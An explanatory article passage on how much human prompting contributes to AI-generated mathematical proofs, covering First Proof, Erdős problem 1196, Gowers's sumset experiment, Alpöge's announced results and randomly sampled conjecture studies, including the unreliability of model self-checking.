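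The team also asks whether a solution is still autonomous if a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point and the AI then makes the argument rigorous. The team leans towards yes, provided that the transcript is public and the question contains no mathematical ideas, but adds that only an expert would know which point to question. Experiments by Tyen and colleagues support that worry, since telling a model where an error was, without explaining it, helped the model correct some of its answers.

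OpenAI also entered, and experts regard five of its solutions as correct. OpenAI said that people had guided the model but did not disclose how. Its five solutions and Aletheia's six are therefore weak evidence of which system is better at working alone.

For the next round, the organisers ran every test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems one shot at ten new questions, with a 24-hour limit, and published the logs. For seven of the questions, referees who did not know which system had written each proof accepted at least one answer. This design nearly guarantees that the successes involved no human prompting. But the study did not also test the systems with human help, so it cannot show how much a mathematician's messages would have added.

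### When the chatbot decides that the proof is right

Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT in 2026 to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Price and the student Kevin Barreto usually paste ChatGPT's proof back into the chatbot, have it look for errors and make it try again until it says the proof looks correct, according to Castelvecchi's *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026).

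This loop ends when the chatbot itself approves the proof. Stopping does not depend on an answer key, and the person pasting the text need not know whether the proof is right, so a scaffold could carry out this self-correction automatically. Any improvement comes from the model and the extra computation. But the loop also ends if the chatbot approves a wrong proof, and Castelvecchi notes that language models miss many errors in proofs and report others that do not exist.

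Aletheia's results show how often such approval can be wrong. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and its checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear judgement on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Only 13 correctly addressed the intended question, and solutions to nine of those problems were already in the literature. Later versions did better on First Proof, where nine of the 12 answers they submitted were correct.

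The proof for problem 1196 got a more reliable check after the loop ended, when Barreto used software to translate it into Lean, whose checker accepted it. If Lean had rejected the proof and Price had pasted the error message into the chat, the loop would have included a correct verdict and a diagnostic, again without anyone supplying a mathematical idea.

### Separating "continue" from mathematical ideas

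In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an unusually detailed record of using the model on questions about sumsets. The *h*-fold sumset of a set of *k* whole numbers contains every total you can get by adding *h* of them, with repeats allowed. The question was how large the numbers must be to produce every possible sumset size. A recent paper by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, led to a bound that grows exponentially with *k*.

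| Gowers's request | Time taken | What it told ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| See what it could do for general *h* | 16 min 41 s | The goal; it built on Rajagopal's published argument |
| Write up the improved bound | 47 min 39 s | Nothing mathematical |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | A more ambitious goal |
| Check the technical statements it had listed | 9 min 12 s | Nothing new, since ChatGPT had named them |
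| Write up the result | 31 min 40 s | Nothing mathematical |

The third and fourth requests led to a polynomial bound. Rajagopal judged it almost certainly correct and called the main idea original and clever. Gowers says he contributed no mathematical input, and the requests in the table mostly support this.

Rajagopal's contribution is harder to classify. Before the third request, he had read the first result and thought about how to improve it. In a guest section of the post, he says that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether certain sets in his construction could be replaced by sets of much smaller numbers with similar sumsets. He did not know whether such sets existed, so the question did not imply an answer. But it identified the part of the proof that had to change, and First Proof's rules exclude that kind of help. ChatGPT had also speculated about the next step and might have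 arrived at the same question on its own. The exact text of its speculation and of the third request would settle how much Rajagopal added.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a clearer example of a hint, given to a system of several agents that work alongside a mathematician. Marc Lackenby asked the system about an open problem in group theory. One agent wrote a proof and another found a flaw in it. Lackenby pointed out a way to repair the argument, and the system then wrote a complete and correct proof. The AI found the approach and the error, but nobody knows whether it would have found the repair on its own.

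The public record of the prompting can be much less complete for the most famous results of 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps. Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, noted at the time that nobody had published how he prompted the model. Anyone could verify the counterexample, but doing so doesn't show whether the model found it after one neutral request or after weeks of expert advice.

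Alpöge, who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, has described how they found it. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he began in a simpler setting and steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof. The 17 million lines of Lean code establish that the theorem is true, but they don't show which ideas Claude could have found alone.

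### The attempts nobody reports

A case report with a full transcript proves that a model succeeded at least once with a particular set of messages, which refutes any claim that such a model could never solve the problem. It does not give the success rate with or without those messages, and readers usually cannot tell how many other attempts failed. If 100 people each give a model a different problem that it has a 1% chance of solving, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a success to report.

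Some developers now publish the number of attempts. Liu (2026) records in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, covering 372 families of results, after its model had tried about 4,000 problems. Torres (2026) cites a report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of these results came from a single prompt. These figures do not give an exact success rate, because a family may cover several problems and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

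Random sampling avoids selecting for famous or promising problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and gave GPT models a standard prompt to "prove or refute" each one, without suggesting which answer was right. If the model reported that it had not resolved a conjecture, a stronger model tried again after being shown the earlier attempt, for at most three passes in total.

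| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures without advice on the particular problem, and 84% of the answers passed a review by another copy of the same model. No experts checked the answers, and some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture was carelessly stated. One was the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

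About a third of the proposed answers came from the second and third passes. Those passes also used stronger models and had no web search, so that share does not measure the value of retrying alone. As in Price's loop, the model's own assessment determined whether a problem was retried, so a problem got no second attempt if the model had marked a wrong proof as correct.

The first pass cost a median of about $0.97 per conjecture. At that price, a mathematician with a new result could often run the missing control before publishing, by giving the same model the original question several more times without the later messages. That would be much harder for a project like Alpöge's, which took months.
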